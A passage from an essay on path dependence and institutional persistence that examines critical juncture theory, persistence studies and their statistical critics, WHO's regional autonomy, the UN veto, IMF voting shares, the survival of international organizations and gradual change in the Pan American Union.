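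Capoccia and Kelemen object that Arthur's island leaves out power. The same objection applies to the urn, because chance decides every draw. In politics, a president may be able to do the equivalent of adding a thousand red balls, or emptying the urn and starting again.

This objection seems right about how a path begins but less so about what keeps it going. Napoleon could impose a rule of the road in a year of conquest, whereas a ruler today, however powerful, would have to rebuild junctions and replace buses. In Pierson's argument about authority, power also matters in the later stages, because whoever wins the early draws can bias the later ones in their own favour. If so, a head start helps people who hold office more than we would expect from the urn, and helps those who have only a good draft less.

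### Reactive sequences and Lieberson's calculation

An early choice can also have lasting effects because people fight it. Mahoney (2000), in *Path dependence in historical sociology*, distinguishes self-reinforcing sequences, in which people keep reproducing an institutional pattern over a long period, from reactive sequences. He defines reactive sequences as chains of "temporally ordered and causally connected" events (quoted in Understanding Society). Each event is a response to the one before, and the chain can lead far from the original choice or even undo it.

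Dunning finds reactive sequences in Roberts's work on Latin American party systems. In Venezuela, the reaction against free-market reform began with riots in 1989 and led to Hugo Chávez's election as president in 1998. The decision to adopt the reforms had major consequences, but many of the reforms did not survive. Whether a plan lasts depends partly on who benefits from it and partly on who is provoked into organizing against it.

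Ebbinghaus (2005) distinguishes two images of path dependence. One is a trail that more people follow as it becomes better trodden. The other is a road junction, where each turning determines which turnings a traveller can take later. Critical juncture theorists often begin with the junction and then use the trail to explain why nobody reversed the original choice.

Lieberson's challenge to path dependence is most serious for long chains of separate events. Dunning illustrates it with a path of three steps, each of which has a 0.8 chance of going as the theory expects. If the steps are independent, the chance that a country stays on the path throughout is:

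0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

A historian can explain each step in a sequence convincingly even though the whole sequence was improbable. If each of three steps has a 0.7 chance of following from the one before, the chance of all three happening is about 0.34. For ten steps at 0.8 each, it is about 0.11.

Dunning suggests that processes like the Pólya urn may escape this challenge. They do if the chance of leaving the path falls quickly enough. Suppose it is 0.2 at the first step and halves at each later step. The chance of staying on the path for three steps is then 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.68, and it never drops below 0.65 however many steps follow. If a veto rule keeps the risk low but constant, the chance of staying on the path keeps falling. A rule with a 99% chance of surviving each year has about a 61% chance of lasting fifty years and a 37% chance of lasting a century.

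Increasing returns do not make later events more certain in a reactive sequence. A riot may make an election upset more likely, but the upset need not be any more certain than the riot was. Even in a self-reinforcing sequence, an institution's long survival does not prove that leaving it became harder. If a hundred institutions each face a constant 10% risk of abolition every decade, about 35 will last a century by luck. To show increasing returns, a historian needs evidence that attempts to switch became rarer or harder over time.

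### Legacies measured over centuries

Economists have looked for long legacies by comparing many places. During the Black Death, many people blamed Jews for the plague, and some German towns massacred their Jewish communities. In *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth (2012) found that these towns also had more violence against Jews in the 1920s, nearly six centuries later, than towns without pogroms.

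History News Network's *Hate Over the Very Long Term* suggests that hatred of Jews may have lasted so long because parents taught children to distrust outsiders in general, and because passion plays, which re-enact the death of Jesus, kept up the belief that Jews were to blame for it. The pattern does not hold in the trading cities of the Hanseatic League, where people often met foreigners. This exception makes the explanation more credible, because we would expect it if everyday contact weakened inherited prejudice.

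Voigtländer and Voth's study is an imperfect fit for critical juncture theory, because they use the massacres to measure how anti-Semitic a town already was. If their findings are right, prejudice from before 1348 survived for centuries, and the plague may not have changed any town's course.

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, questioned the statistics behind many such studies. They usually report a high t-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of its uncertainty. By convention, a value of about 2 counts as significant because chance alone should produce one that large only about 5% of the time. That holds if the observations are independent, but neighbouring towns resemble each other in wealth, religion, farming and other ways. Researchers who treat them as independent therefore underestimate the uncertainty in their results.

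In a longer version of the paper, Conley and Kelly (2024) show how large this error can be. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a square and gave each town two values, one labelled historical and the other modern. Neighbouring towns had similar values, but the two sets of values were unrelated. Even so, the t-statistic was above 2 in 38% of their simulations and above 4 in 8%. For estimating an average, the 250 towns provided only about as much information as 12 independent ones.

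Conley and Kelly then took one of the main results from each of 30 published studies and corrected for regional trends and for the resemblance between neighbours. Only two remained significant at the 5% level, and two more at the 10% level. A well-known study by Melissa Dell links poverty in parts of Peru today to a colonial system of forced labour in mines. Adding a simple geographical trend to one of its regressions raised the probability of getting such a result by chance from 0.1% to 32%. The result they took from Voigtländer and Voth held up better at this stage, with the probability staying at 1.2%, though the check did not yet correct for resemblance between neighbours. Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result means the data are too imprecise to tell whether history had an effect.

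In *Persistence*, a survey of the field, Voth disputes the critics. He acknowledges that researchers often credit the wrong cause or try many tests until one succeeds, but he concludes that persistence is real and that the useful questions are how it works and when it breaks down. His own study has faced further challenges. Guinnane and Hoffman (2025) re-examined it as an influential example of the genre, and Joseph Francis recoded its historical sources with language models and judged the findings fragile. Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply in *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis* that Francis misread many of the sources and that most of their results remain significant even with his coding.

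Their preferred test, which compares nearby towns with and without medieval pogroms, also partly answers Kelly. Neighbouring towns share the same regional trends, so those trends cannot explain a difference between them. But each pair of towns may still resemble other pairs nearby, so the test does not remove the whole problem. A legacy lasting centuries remains plausible in this case, though it is unproven in most of the others. None of these comparisons can show by itself whether increasing returns sustained the legacy.

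### Where choices do not last

People build their plans around a rule only if they expect others to obey it and future governments to keep it. The political scientists Steven Levitsky and María Victoria Murillo argue that scholars take both for granted because they developed their theories of institutions mostly in rich countries with strong states. Levitsky and Murillo judge an institution's strength by whether officials enforce it and whether it lasts, and they find that many Latin American institutions fail one or both tests.

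Ecuador adopted its twentieth constitution in 2008, after less than two centuries of independence. A company that expects the next president to rewrite the law has little reason to train staff or design products for the current one. Few people then have a stake in the law, so the next president meets little resistance when he rewrites it. Adaptive expectations operate here too, but they sustain a habit of replacing rules. A law's age alone is also poor evidence of lock-in, because a law can survive for decades when nobody enforces it and its opponents don't bother to repeal it.

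Michael Bernhard examined countries that go from one juncture to another in *Chronic Instability and the Limits of Path Dependence* (2015). Germany between 1918 and 1949 is an extreme example. Within 31 years Germans lived under a monarchy, a republic, a dictatorship and foreign occupation, and then in two separate states. Hitler's appointment as chancellor in January 1933 changed the world, yet the regime it created lasted only twelve years. A decision can therefore matter a great deal even if its institutions don't last. The usual model of a juncture followed by a stable path fits only countries whose institutions stabilize afterward.

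Political instability makes a proposal easier to get adopted but harder to keep in force. Suppose a plan has a 20% chance of adoption in an unstable country, where reforms last five years on average, and a 5% chance in a stable one, where they last sixty. The expected time in force is one year in the unstable country and three in the stable one. The stable country is therefore the better place to work, unless the problem is urgent and five years of the right policy would solve it.

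## How long founding designs last in international organizations

Many founding rules of international organizations have lasted for generations, even though no government stands above the members to enforce them. Members can stop paying, leave or set up a rival organization.

An organization can survive while its rules change. The commission that oversees shipping on the Rhine, for example, was founded in 1815 but works under a convention of 1868. Rules can also survive after the members they favoured have lost much of their power, and an organization can influence its successors after it has closed. The World Health Organization (WHO) is a good test of how long rules and influence last because reformers spent half a century trying to undo one feature of its design.

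### A Pan-American head start

WHO has six regional organizations. The member states in each region choose a director, who controls most of the money and staff that reach individual countries. Other United Nations agencies have regional offices too, but none with this much autonomy. Hanrieder (2015), in *The path-dependent design of international organizations*, traces this autonomy to a body that already existed when governments began to design WHO.

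The Pan American Sanitary Bureau had served as the health agency of most American states since 1902. In the spring of 1946 a committee in Paris considered draft constitutions by Britain, France, the United States and Yugoslavia for a world health organization. Britain and France wanted regional offices to do little more than report on epidemics and give advice. The United States proposed to leave the Bureau some autonomy but put every other region firmly under headquarters.

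Members of the Bureau sent 20 of the 51 delegations to the conference that adopted the constitution, and together they blocked every attempt to dissolve the Bureau. Under the compromise, the Bureau would join WHO "in due course" and by "mutual consent", with no deadline. By contrast, the constitution made the other regional organizations integral parts of WHO, with directors appointed by WHO's Executive Board in agreement with the regional committees.

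Delay then helped the Bureau. WHO could not start work until 26 countries had ratified its constitution, which took until April 1948, nearly two years instead of the expected few months. This was partly because of the Cold War and partly because the Bureau advised its members to delay ratifying until it had a satisfactory agreement. In the meantime, WHO consisted of a small interim commission, and the Bureau's director, Fred Soper, raised money to make his organization too big to absorb. A 1949 agreement made the Bureau WHO's office for the Americas but left it a separate organization with its own name and governing bodies. WHO's leaders thought this violated the constitution and hoped to replace the agreement, but it is still in force.

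The other five regions copied the American example. By 1952 their committees were choosing their own directors and the Executive Board only confirmed them, an arrangement that none of the four drafts had proposed.

American power does not explain the result. Hanrieder points out that the United States told its delegates to make WHO supreme in matters of worldwide concern and pressed the Bureau's members to ratify without conditions. The Bureau had staff, money and 20 friendly governments, while its opponents had mainly drafts. As in Germany in 1990, a working organization limited the options more than prepared texts did.

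### What the regional offices gained from reform

Regional directors could stall any reform, because headquarters depended on them to carry it out and could not remove them. A director-general who had promised results therefore had to win their cooperation, usually by giving them more authority. Hanrieder calls this power-driven path dependence, a form of the increasing returns to power that Pierson described. She compares it to German federalism, where the national government often paid the states for their support and its share of tax revenue fell from 53% in 1970 to 48% in 1983.

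Halfdan Mahler, director-general of the WHO from 1973 to 1988, wanted poor countries to shift money from expensive hospitals to basic care in villages. To win over the regional directors, he let them allocate their budgets without central oversight and appoint nearly all their own staff. In 1975 he wrote that the regions needed more responsibility "however risky this may appear". The directors took the powers but did little for his programme. In 1987 he told the WHO's members that too many of them treated decentralization as "a blank cheque for pocket money".

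New Zealand in 1956, Australia in 1958 and Ireland in 1964 tried to reverse the process by proposing to give the Executive Board and the director-general a real choice of regional directors. The Board debated each proposal at length but made no decision. In 1987 the United States, the largest contributor, made a similar attempt with Guyana, and the Board again failed to agree. Many of its members were health officials from developing countries who hoped for jobs in the regional offices when their terms ended.

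Gro Harlem Brundtland, a former prime minister of Norway, made the most determined attempt at reform after she became director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) in 1998. Within months she had replaced nearly all the top staff at headquarters, moved 750 of its roughly 1,200 employees to new posts and grouped more than 50 programmes into nine clusters. She also wanted a single budget for "One WHO". The regional offices barely took part, and in Africa the budget hardly changed. She left after one term. Her successor, Jong-Wook Lee, set a target of spending about 70% of the budget in regions and countries. In 2010 a later director-general, Margaret Chan, let regional directors appoint even their most senior professional staff.

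Hanrieder (2016), in *Regionalization in the World Health Organization*, treats such attempts as real-world tests of the design's robustness. They are better evidence of robustness than the design's age alone. The early tests were mild because New Zealand, Australia and Ireland had little influence in WHO, but those of 1987 and 1998 were serious.

Decolonization is a partly competing explanation, and it may well explain much of why later reformers failed. By the 1970s most WHO members were countries that received its help, and they might have preferred regional control whatever had happened in 1946. But decolonization can't explain how the design began, because the regions were already choosing their own directors while most of Africa was still under colonial rule.

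### The American withdrawal and the cuts of 2025 and 2026

Hanrieder noted that WHO's regional structure had never been tested by a coalition of major powers threatening to leave unless that structure changed. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw, and Bloomberg Government's *US Walks Away From WHO Leaving Unpaid Tab of About $260 Million* (2026) reports that the process ended a year later. The withdrawal was not quite the test Hanrieder described, because Trump's complaints concerned the Covid-19 pandemic, political influence and the size of American payments, and he did not offer to stay in return for a more centralized WHO.

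The loss of American money still forced WHO to decide what to protect. It cut its planned base budget for 2026–27 by 21%, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion. The figures below, in millions of dollars, come from the WHO Regional Committee for Africa's *Programme budget 2026–2027* (2025), with the regions added together.

| Part of WHO | 2024–25 | 2026–27 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six regions, including country offices | 3,499 | 3,001 | −14% |
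| Headquarters | 1,468 | 1,125 | −23% |
| Global technical centres | none listed | 140 | new |
| Headquarters and technical centres together | 1,468 | 1,265 | −14% |

Headquarters seems to have lost much more than the regions, but the difference disappears if the new technical centres took over work headquarters used to do. Either way, the regions' share of the base budget was 70% in both periods, the target Lee had set two decades earlier.

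WHO's staff cuts slightly favoured the regions over headquarters. Health Policy Watch's *WHO cutting up to 28% of staff by June 2026* reports projected cuts of 28% at headquarters, 25% in Africa and 24% in Europe. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, criticizes this pattern in *Three Issues to Watch at WHA79*. Its researchers had proposed a leaner WHO with more of its resources at headquarters and fewer in individual countries.

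In May 2026 WHO's members began a review of global health institutions. The review's terms rule out proposals to merge agencies or change their mandates, according to Health Policy Watch's *WHA Advances Global Health Architecture Reform*. The Center for Global Development (CGD) found no such restriction in the versions of the terms discussed in February and April, and suspects it was added after late lobbying. Think Global Health's *WHO Elections* adds that the review does not clearly address WHO's internal structure, in which regional offices answer both to their own committees and to the director-general.

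The agreement of 1949 has also had an effect that its drafters can hardly have intended. Because the Pan-American body, now the Pan American Health Organization, is legally separate, a government can leave WHO and remain a member of its American branch. Health Policy Watch's *Argentina says its not withdrawing from Pan American Health Organization* reports that Argentina announced it would do this. The United States has also stayed, but Health Policy Watch's *US proposal to eliminate PAHO funding raises alarm over hemispheric health security* puts its unpaid dues at more than $135 million. Even so, American officials at the organization's council that September warned it against spending on climate and gender issues, according to *PAHO’s Annual Meeting Opens Amid Political Tension* (Samantaroy, 2026).

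WHO itself will probably survive the United States' withdrawal. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 international organizations since 1909 and found that withdrawals did not, on average, make an organization more likely to end. A founding member's departure did raise the risk, but an economic power's departure was associated with a better chance of survival, often because it prompted reforms or the country came back. The United States is both, so the two findings point in opposite directions. Members have returned to WHO before. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out from 1949 onwards, WHO listed them as inactive, and most had returned by the late 1950s.

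### The Security Council veto

WHO's regional directors gained their autonomy despite the organization's constitution, whereas the UN Charter protects the position of the Security Council's five permanent members.

In 1944 the great powers agreed that the UN Security Council would have permanent members, but not on how it would vote. The Soviet Union wanted a veto over almost everything, even in disputes it was involved in. At Yalta in February 1945 Stalin accepted an American formula. Each permanent member could veto substantive decisions but not procedural ones, and would abstain from votes on the peaceful settlement of disputes to which it was a party.

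When 50 countries met in San Francisco in the spring of 1945 to write the UN Charter, Australia led an attempt to exempt all decisions on the peaceful settlement of disputes from the veto. The great powers answered that there would be no organization without the veto, and the American senator Tom Connally tore up a copy of the draft to make the point. The Australian amendment lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions.

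The smaller countries obtained a promise that, after ten years, the General Assembly would consider holding a conference to review the UN Charter. In 1955 the Assembly agreed to hold one at an appropriate time, but it has never set a date.

Each permanent member can also block any amendment that would remove its veto. An amendment to the Charter requires the support of two-thirds of the members, now 129 of 193, and ratification by all five permanent members. A permanent member can decline to ratify without having to defend its privilege.

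Governments have enlarged the UN Security Council once. By 1963 the UN had grown from 51 members to more than 110, mostly through decolonization, and that year the General Assembly voted 97 to 11 to raise the number of elected seats from six to ten, which would take the Council from 11 members to 15. Of the permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and Britain and the United States abstained. Yet all five had ratified the change by August 1965, probably because they did not want to offend dozens of new states over a reform that did not affect their veto.

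Governments have negotiated over a further enlargement of the Council in a standing forum of the General Assembly since 2009, and in September 2024 they promised again to make it more representative. By late 2026 they had adopted no amendment, partly because of the veto and partly because they disagree about permanent seats. Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats for themselves. A group that includes Italy and Pakistan opposes any new permanent seats for individual countries, and the African Union wants two permanent seats with full veto rights. No proposal for this enlargement has won the support of two-thirds of the members, so the permanent members have not had to block one.

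Britain and France have kept their vetoes in the UN Security Council even though they are less powerful than when the rule was made. They were imperial powers in 1945 and are now medium-sized economies. Neither has cast a veto since 1989, but because they still can, other governments have to consult them.

### Voting shares in the IMF and the World Bank

The founders of the IMF and the World Bank, who met at Bretton Woods in 1944, tied each member's votes mainly to its financial contribution. A member's share of the votes should therefore rise as its economy grows, and how quickly it rises shows how well the early winners have kept their power. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2015), the political scientist Phillip Lipscy used this to compare the two organizations, which have the same origin, nearly the same members and similar voting rules, and which started with similar distributions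 of votes. Lipscy found that voting shares in the World Bank followed economic weight more closely than those in the IMF.

Japan is one of his main examples. By the end of the 1960s it had the second-largest economy in the capitalist world. It became the second-largest shareholder in the World Bank in 1984, but did not reach second place in the IMF until the early 1990s, when it shared the position with Germany.

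Lipscy attributes the difference to competition. A government that dislikes the World Bank can put its money into a regional development bank or lend directly, so the Bank's leading members have reason to accommodate it. A lender of last resort such as the IMF is much harder to replace, because it needs reserves from many countries that are unlikely to need help at the same time. Dissatisfied IMF members have had fewer alternatives, so its leading members could delay accommodating them.

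Later events fit this account fairly well. In 2010 the IMF's members agreed to shift votes towards China and other growing economies, but the US Congress did not approve the change until December 2015. By then China had organized a new development bank, which opened a few weeks later. China, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa had also set up a rival reserve fund. But that fund still depends on the IMF, because a member can draw only 30% of its maximum loan without an IMF programme.

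Two organizations make a small sample, and they differ in more than the competition they face. A member's votes in the IMF depend on its quota, which also affects how much it may borrow, so members have more to lose when quotas change. The comparison is still stronger than most in this field, because the organizations' common origins rule out many other explanations.

The United States has kept its veto in both the IMF and the World Bank even though its share of the votes has fallen. In the IMF, its share fell from about a third at the start to about 16.5% now. The most important decisions once needed 80% of the votes, so a member with more than 20% could block them. As the American share fell towards 20%, members raised the requirement to 85%, in the IMF from 1969 and in the World Bank in 1989. The change preserved the influence that the founding rule had given the United States.

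### What keeps a design in place

Amendment thresholds are the most visible of these protections, but their effect depends on who holds the blocking votes. A two-thirds rule alone did not stop the enlargement of 1963. The veto is protected because each country that benefits from it must consent to its removal. The same arrangement protected seats on the European Commission. The European Union's Lisbon Treaty provided for a smaller Commission, but every government stood to lose a seat and could block the cut. In 2013, as Hanrieder notes, governments decided to keep one commissioner per country.

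The threshold for amending the constitution hardly mattered at WHO. New Zealand, Australia and Ireland asked the Board only to apply the constitution as written, and they still failed. The regional design survived because regional staff controlled daily work and because governments and officials who gained from it sat on the Board. A centralized constitution therefore does not necessarily create a centralized organization. The first few years of practice can matter more, especially if another body already has staff in the field.

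Staff can defend their unit even when most member states want to change it. The programme divisions of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, have survived decades of complaints about duplication. When members asked UNESCO to move work to regional and country offices, the divisions administered the move and so extended their control to the new offices.

A lack of rivals helps explain the IMF's slow change but not WHO's. Donors have created many competing health organizations because, as Think Global Health observes, they judged WHO unable or unwilling to do certain jobs. By Lipscy's argument, this competition should have forced WHO to adapt. Instead, it let dissatisfied donors work around the regional offices, so donors had less reason to fight those offices. Competition seems to change an organization's rules only if its privileged members fear losing those who leave.

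Money can also shift influence while the rules stay the same. Every WHO member has one vote, but CGD reports that membership dues cover only 17% of the base budget and that donors specify the use of 91% of voluntary contributions. A wealthy country can therefore decide a good deal of what WHO does through its donations.

### Vetoes and exit clauses for weaker founders

Some founders write safeguards into the treaty because they distrust one another. Weak states have reason to fear an organization run by a few strong ones, but the strong states want them to join because cooperation without them would be less effective and less legitimate. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans, in *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, found that the more unequal the founders were, the more likely the treaty was to contain a veto for every member or a clause letting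 members leave.

Vetoes and exit clauses partly replace each other. Exit clauses appear in 41% of the treaties that require unanimity, where every member already has a veto. They appear in 57% of those that use majority voting with one vote per state, and in 77% of those that give some members more votes than others. The IMF belongs to the last group. An adviser to the US State Department wrote that a small country's right to withdraw "acts as a brake" on larger ones tempted to use their votes without restraint.

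Daßler and colleagues report that exit clauses do not make withdrawal from an international organization more likely. They see a different danger as power shifts, because the strong countries that once granted these safeguards are losing control over votes and staff and have begun to use vetoes and threats of exit themselves.

The pattern holds only on average, and two of the most important postwar organizations do not fit it. The UN's founders were extremely unequal, yet they gave the veto only to the strongest members and included no exit clause. WHO's constitution has no exit clause either, but the United States, the strongest founder, wrote a safeguard for itself. When Congress approved American membership in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided that the country had met its financial obligations for the current year. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from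 World Health Organization, leaving debt* reports that WHO puts the debt at $278 million and does not regard the withdrawal as complete until the United States pays.

### How many organizations die

The UN, WHO and IMF are famous partly because they survived. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2021) avoided this survivorship bias in *What kills international organisations?* by tracing 561 intergovernmental organizations created between 1815 and 2006. Of these, 216 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2016.

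International organizations ended mostly in periods of war or depression. During the First World War and its aftermath, non-technical organizations ended at a rate of 46% per decade, against 11% for technical ones, such as those that set standards for telegraphs or weights. In the years around the Second World War, the rates were 38% and 16%. Technical organizations lost this advantage in the Great Depression, when they ended at a rate of 29% per decade, perhaps because governments stopped paying for them. In the 1980s, only about 6% of all organizations ended.

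Small organizations ended more often than large ones, and young ones more often than old ones. From 1939 to 1949, 55% of those less than ten years old ended, twice the overall rate. Of the 45 organizations that survived that period, 19 dated from before 1914, and 14 of these still exist. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, outlasted several later rivals and took over their work.

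The risk of death falls over an organization's first 50 years and then levels off. Increasing returns would produce this pattern, but so would fragile organizations dying first. Suppose half of all new organizations face a constant 30% risk of ending in each decade, and the other half a constant 5% risk. The average risk is 17.5% at first. After 50 years most of the fragile organizations have gone, and the average among the survivors is about 9.5%, although no organization has become any safer. Death rates alone therefore cannot separate the two explanations, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's case studies help to do so.

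In one of these cases, luck and geography mattered more than design. The European Commission for the Danube, founded in 1856, could collect tolls, borrow money and issue binding rules. These powers enabled it to survive a near-bankruptcy in 1866 and the Depression. Nazi Germany declared it dissolved in 1940, and after the war the Soviet Union controlled most of the river and refused to restore it. The Rhine Commission, which Germany had also left in 1936, survived because the western Allies controlled the Rhine.

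An organization that still exists may do very little. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, examined international economic organizations with a secretariat and staff from 1950 onwards. She counted one as alive if it held at least one internal meeting a year and made some progress towards its goals. About 52% were alive and 10% were effectively dead. The remaining 38%, or about two in five of those that had not died, were what she calls zombies, which kept their offices open and met fairly regularly but achieved little.

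Gray explains the difference mainly by whether an organization can attract good staff and let them make policy. The founders affect both when they choose where to put the secretariat, since capable people are reluctant to move somewhere with low salaries or political unrest. An organization can also fall short of its original goals and still succeed at something else. The Economic Community of West African States, founded in 1975 to promote trade, made little progress on that goal but became an effective peacekeeping organization in the 1990s. Gray has since proposed a scheme that treats change as a separate category and compares each organization's activity with its own past.

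### What remains after an organization ends

When governments close an organization, they often still need something like it. In *Governance abhors a vacuum*, Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild (2023) looked for traces of 26 major organizations that had ended, selected from a dataset of 534 because they had a large membership, strong institutions or at least 50 staff. They gave each one up to three points for legal and institutional continuity (functions, structure and legal texts) and up to three for assets (property, personnel and a full transfer of what it owned).

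Other institutions had taken over nine of the 26 defunct organizations more or less completely and parts of another 12. No institution took over any part of the other five, which included the Warsaw Pact and Comecon, the Soviet bloc's economic organization. Several of the five had depended on one dominant member, and when that member weakened, nobody else wanted the work to continue.

The figure of 21 out of 26 is less impressive than it sounds, because major organizations are the likeliest to leave something behind, as Dijkstra and colleagues acknowledge, and a partial score can mean very little. For instance, UNESCO took over the functions of the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, but the only assets it received were a few boxes of archives. The study shows that cooperation on a subject usually continues, not that the old design does. The UN took over the League of Nations' headquarters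 in Geneva and about 200 of its officials, but did not keep the League's general rule that council decisions needed unanimity.

Some legacies lasted even though the founders of the new organization wanted no connection with the old one. The International Institute of Agriculture opened in Rome in 1905 with money and a building from the king of Italy, and under Mussolini it became a tool of fascist policy. In 1943 the Allies began planning what became the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) without inviting any of the Institute's officials, and the new constitution did not mention the Institute. Yet the FAO's functions closely resembled the Institute's, and it inherited the library and archives. A few years after the war Italy offered the FAO a building on generous terms, and in 1951 the FAO moved from Washington to Rome, although two-thirds of its staff refused to go.

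## Large change without a critical juncture

The Pan American Sanitary Bureau, which kept its independence when governments founded WHO, began in 1902 as an offshoot of a small Washington office that published trade statistics. By 1910 that office had become the Pan American Union. Long and Schulz (2022), in *Compensatory Layering and the Birth of the Multipurpose Multilateral IGO*, identify the Union as the first organization in which governments cooperated on many subjects at once under shared rules, as they later did in the League of Nations and the United Nations. No single conference decided to turn the statistics office into an organization of this kind.

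Critical juncture theory does little to explain such cases, and scholars have developed a rival account of them. In *Beyond Continuity* (2005), Streeck and Thelen collected studies of economic institutions in rich democracies. Their introduction complained that other researchers understated change or treated all of it as "minor adaptive adjustments". Mahoney and Thelen developed a more general theory in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010). They see an institution as a settlement that people go on contesting. The losers keep looking for openings, and the winners have to keep working to hold what they have. Suharto, for example, ruled Indonesia for three decades, but only by building one supporting coalition after another.

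The losers find openings because no rule covers every situation, and because the judges and officials who apply a rule often did not write it.

### Layering, drift and conversion

Layering means adding new rules to old ones that stay in force. Donors did this at WHO when they failed to reform it and paid for special programmes instead. Each addition may be small, but together they can change how the whole organization works.

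Drift occurs when people leave a rule unchanged while circumstances change, so that the rule's effects change. As Japanese voters moved to the cities after the Second World War, the governing Liberal Democratic Party, which was strong in the countryside, avoided reallocating parliamentary seats to match. By 1972 a vote in the most favoured district counted for about five times as much as one in the least favoured.

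Conversion means putting an existing rule to a new use or giving it a new reading. The UN Charter requires the "concurring votes" of the permanent members for important Security Council decisions, which seems to mean that all five must vote yes. From 1946 the Council's members let decisions pass when a permanent member abstained, and in 1971 the International Court of Justice accepted this practice, although nobody had amended the text on that point.

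Mahoney and Thelen add displacement, the replacement of old rules by new ones, which can be sudden or slow. They predict which kind of change is likeliest from how easily defenders can block change and how much freedom people have in applying the rules:

| | Little freedom in applying the rules | Much freedom in applying the rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can easily block change** | Layering | Drift |
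| **Defenders cannot easily block change** | Displacement | Conversion |

The prediction about conversion looks doubtful. Mahoney and Thelen reason that people who can veto a new law can usually also stop a new reading of the old one. But the Security Council reinterpreted its voting rule even though its permanent members hold vetoes, probably because the new reading suited them too. Strong vetoes can also encourage conversion. Capoccia, in *When do institutions “bite”?*, cites later work by Hacker, Pierson and Thelen suggesting that people who cannot get a law changed may turn to courts and officials instead.

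### How the Pan American Union grew

The United States invited the other American republics to a conference in Washington in 1889 and 1890. Governments ignored most of its recommendations, but a committee on customs rules proposed an office to collect and print commercial information. The office had not been on the agenda, and the committee took its design from a union for publishing customs tariffs that governments were then negotiating in Brussels. The US State Department ran the new Commercial Bureau of the American Republics, which had a yearly budget of $36,000, a handful of staff and a bulletin in three languages.

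Latin American governments soon objected to that control. In 1893 Argentina, Colombia and Mexico said they intended to leave, and their departure would probably have ended the Bureau. Its director began to consult members more, and the three stayed. In 1896 Matías Romero, the Mexican minister in Washington, pressed the American secretary of state for reform and leaked the complaints to the press. The members then set up a committee of five to oversee the Bureau. The United States chaired it, but the Latin American members, who served in rotation, could call meetings by majority vote. The same talks produced a recommendation that the Bureau cover all subjects related to its members' economic life.

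Later rounds also dealt with both control of the Bureau and the scope of its work. At a conference in Mexico City in 1901 and 1902, a committee closely followed a Guatemalan plan for reorganizing the Bureau. Every member's diplomatic representative in Washington gained a seat on the governing board, while the American secretary of state kept the chair. The Bureau also took on a library and whatever tasks the conferences assigned to it. In Rio de Janeiro in 1906, Ecuador proposed that the board elect its own chairman. The proposal failed, but members made the Bureau a permanent committee for the conferences and a depositary for their treaties, a role no international organization had held before. In 1910 they renamed it the Pan American Union. Many delegates again asked for an elected chairman, and the next conference, in 1923, adopted a resolution in favour.

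Long and Schulz call this process compensatory layering. The United States did not want to give up control, so it conceded a little and, as compensation, offered to widen the range of subjects the organization covered. The Latin American governments remained dissatisfied and asked for more, but each time they were bargaining over an organization that the previous round had enlarged. Long and Schulz expect this only where members disagree about the design, some are much stronger than others, and everyone regards the organization as the natural place to cooperate. Europe did not meet the last condition. Several rival powers there could each sponsor an organization, so governments created many separate single-task bodies.

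The usual explanations for new international organizations fit this case poorly. The Bureau's purpose was to encourage trade that hardly existed, so the needs of trade do not explain its growth. The United States had no plan for a general organization, and Congress gave the early Bureau weak and inconsistent support.

American policy contributed more to the later growth than the word "compensation" suggests. John Hay, who became secretary of state in 1898, wanted the Bureau to become a great agency for common interests, and Washington gave it more money. Latin American members gained less control than the new rules implied. The US government paid about 70% of the running costs, and American officials tried to keep US occupations in the Caribbean off the conference agenda. Long and Schulz derived their three conditions from this one case, so it cannot test them. They suggest that the UN's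 economic and development bodies grew in a similar way but have not studied those bodies in detail.

### What gradual change implies for preparation

Friedman advised reformers to keep a finished proposal ready until a crisis made it possible. In the Pan American case, reformers didn't need to wait for a crisis. Guatemala had a plan ready for a scheduled conference, and Ecuador's idea of an elected chairman failed in 1906 but won support in 1923. Preparation still helped, but reformers could present their proposals at regular meetings and try again if they were defeated.

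A proposal that is unlikely to pass at any one conference can still have a good chance of passing if it is tried repeatedly. Suppose it has a 15% chance at each of five conferences, and a defeat does not hurt its chances at the next. The chance that at least one conference adopts it is 1 − 0.85⁵, or about 56%. Assuming that defeats do no harm is generous, because a proposal that keeps losing may come to look hopeless. But a plan that depends on one crisis may get no second attempt.

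A foothold, which is a post or clause that gives reformers some influence over how existing rules work, can be more useful than a complete draft. In 1964 the US Congress created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to deal with discrimination at work. Congress gave it very little power in order to get the bill passed, and reformers who held out for a perfect bill might have got nothing. The commission's officials then worked with civil rights groups to bring cases, and the courts read the law broadly. Mahoney and Thelen, drawing on Robert Lieberman's research, report that this turned a weak law into one of the strongest systems of affirmative action in the world.

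Brazil's health reformers built their foothold under a dictatorship. Tulia Falleti found that between 1964 and 1988, supporters of a system run by municipalities joined the existing health services and set up local programmes that worked on different principles. When democracy returned, they had a working model and people who knew how to run it. But they had been lucky that the military government gave them room to work because it wanted to extend its reach into the countryside. The case also suggests that footholds and crises can complement each other, because the new 1988 constitution made universal health care a right.

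Vague rules can also help a reform's opponents, so a reformer who accepts a vague clause takes a risk on who will interpret it. In the early 1980s, France's Socialist government passed laws meant to strengthen trade unions inside firms. Employers used ambiguities in the laws to promote company-level bodies that competed with the unions, and the unions ended up weaker.

### Limits set at the founding

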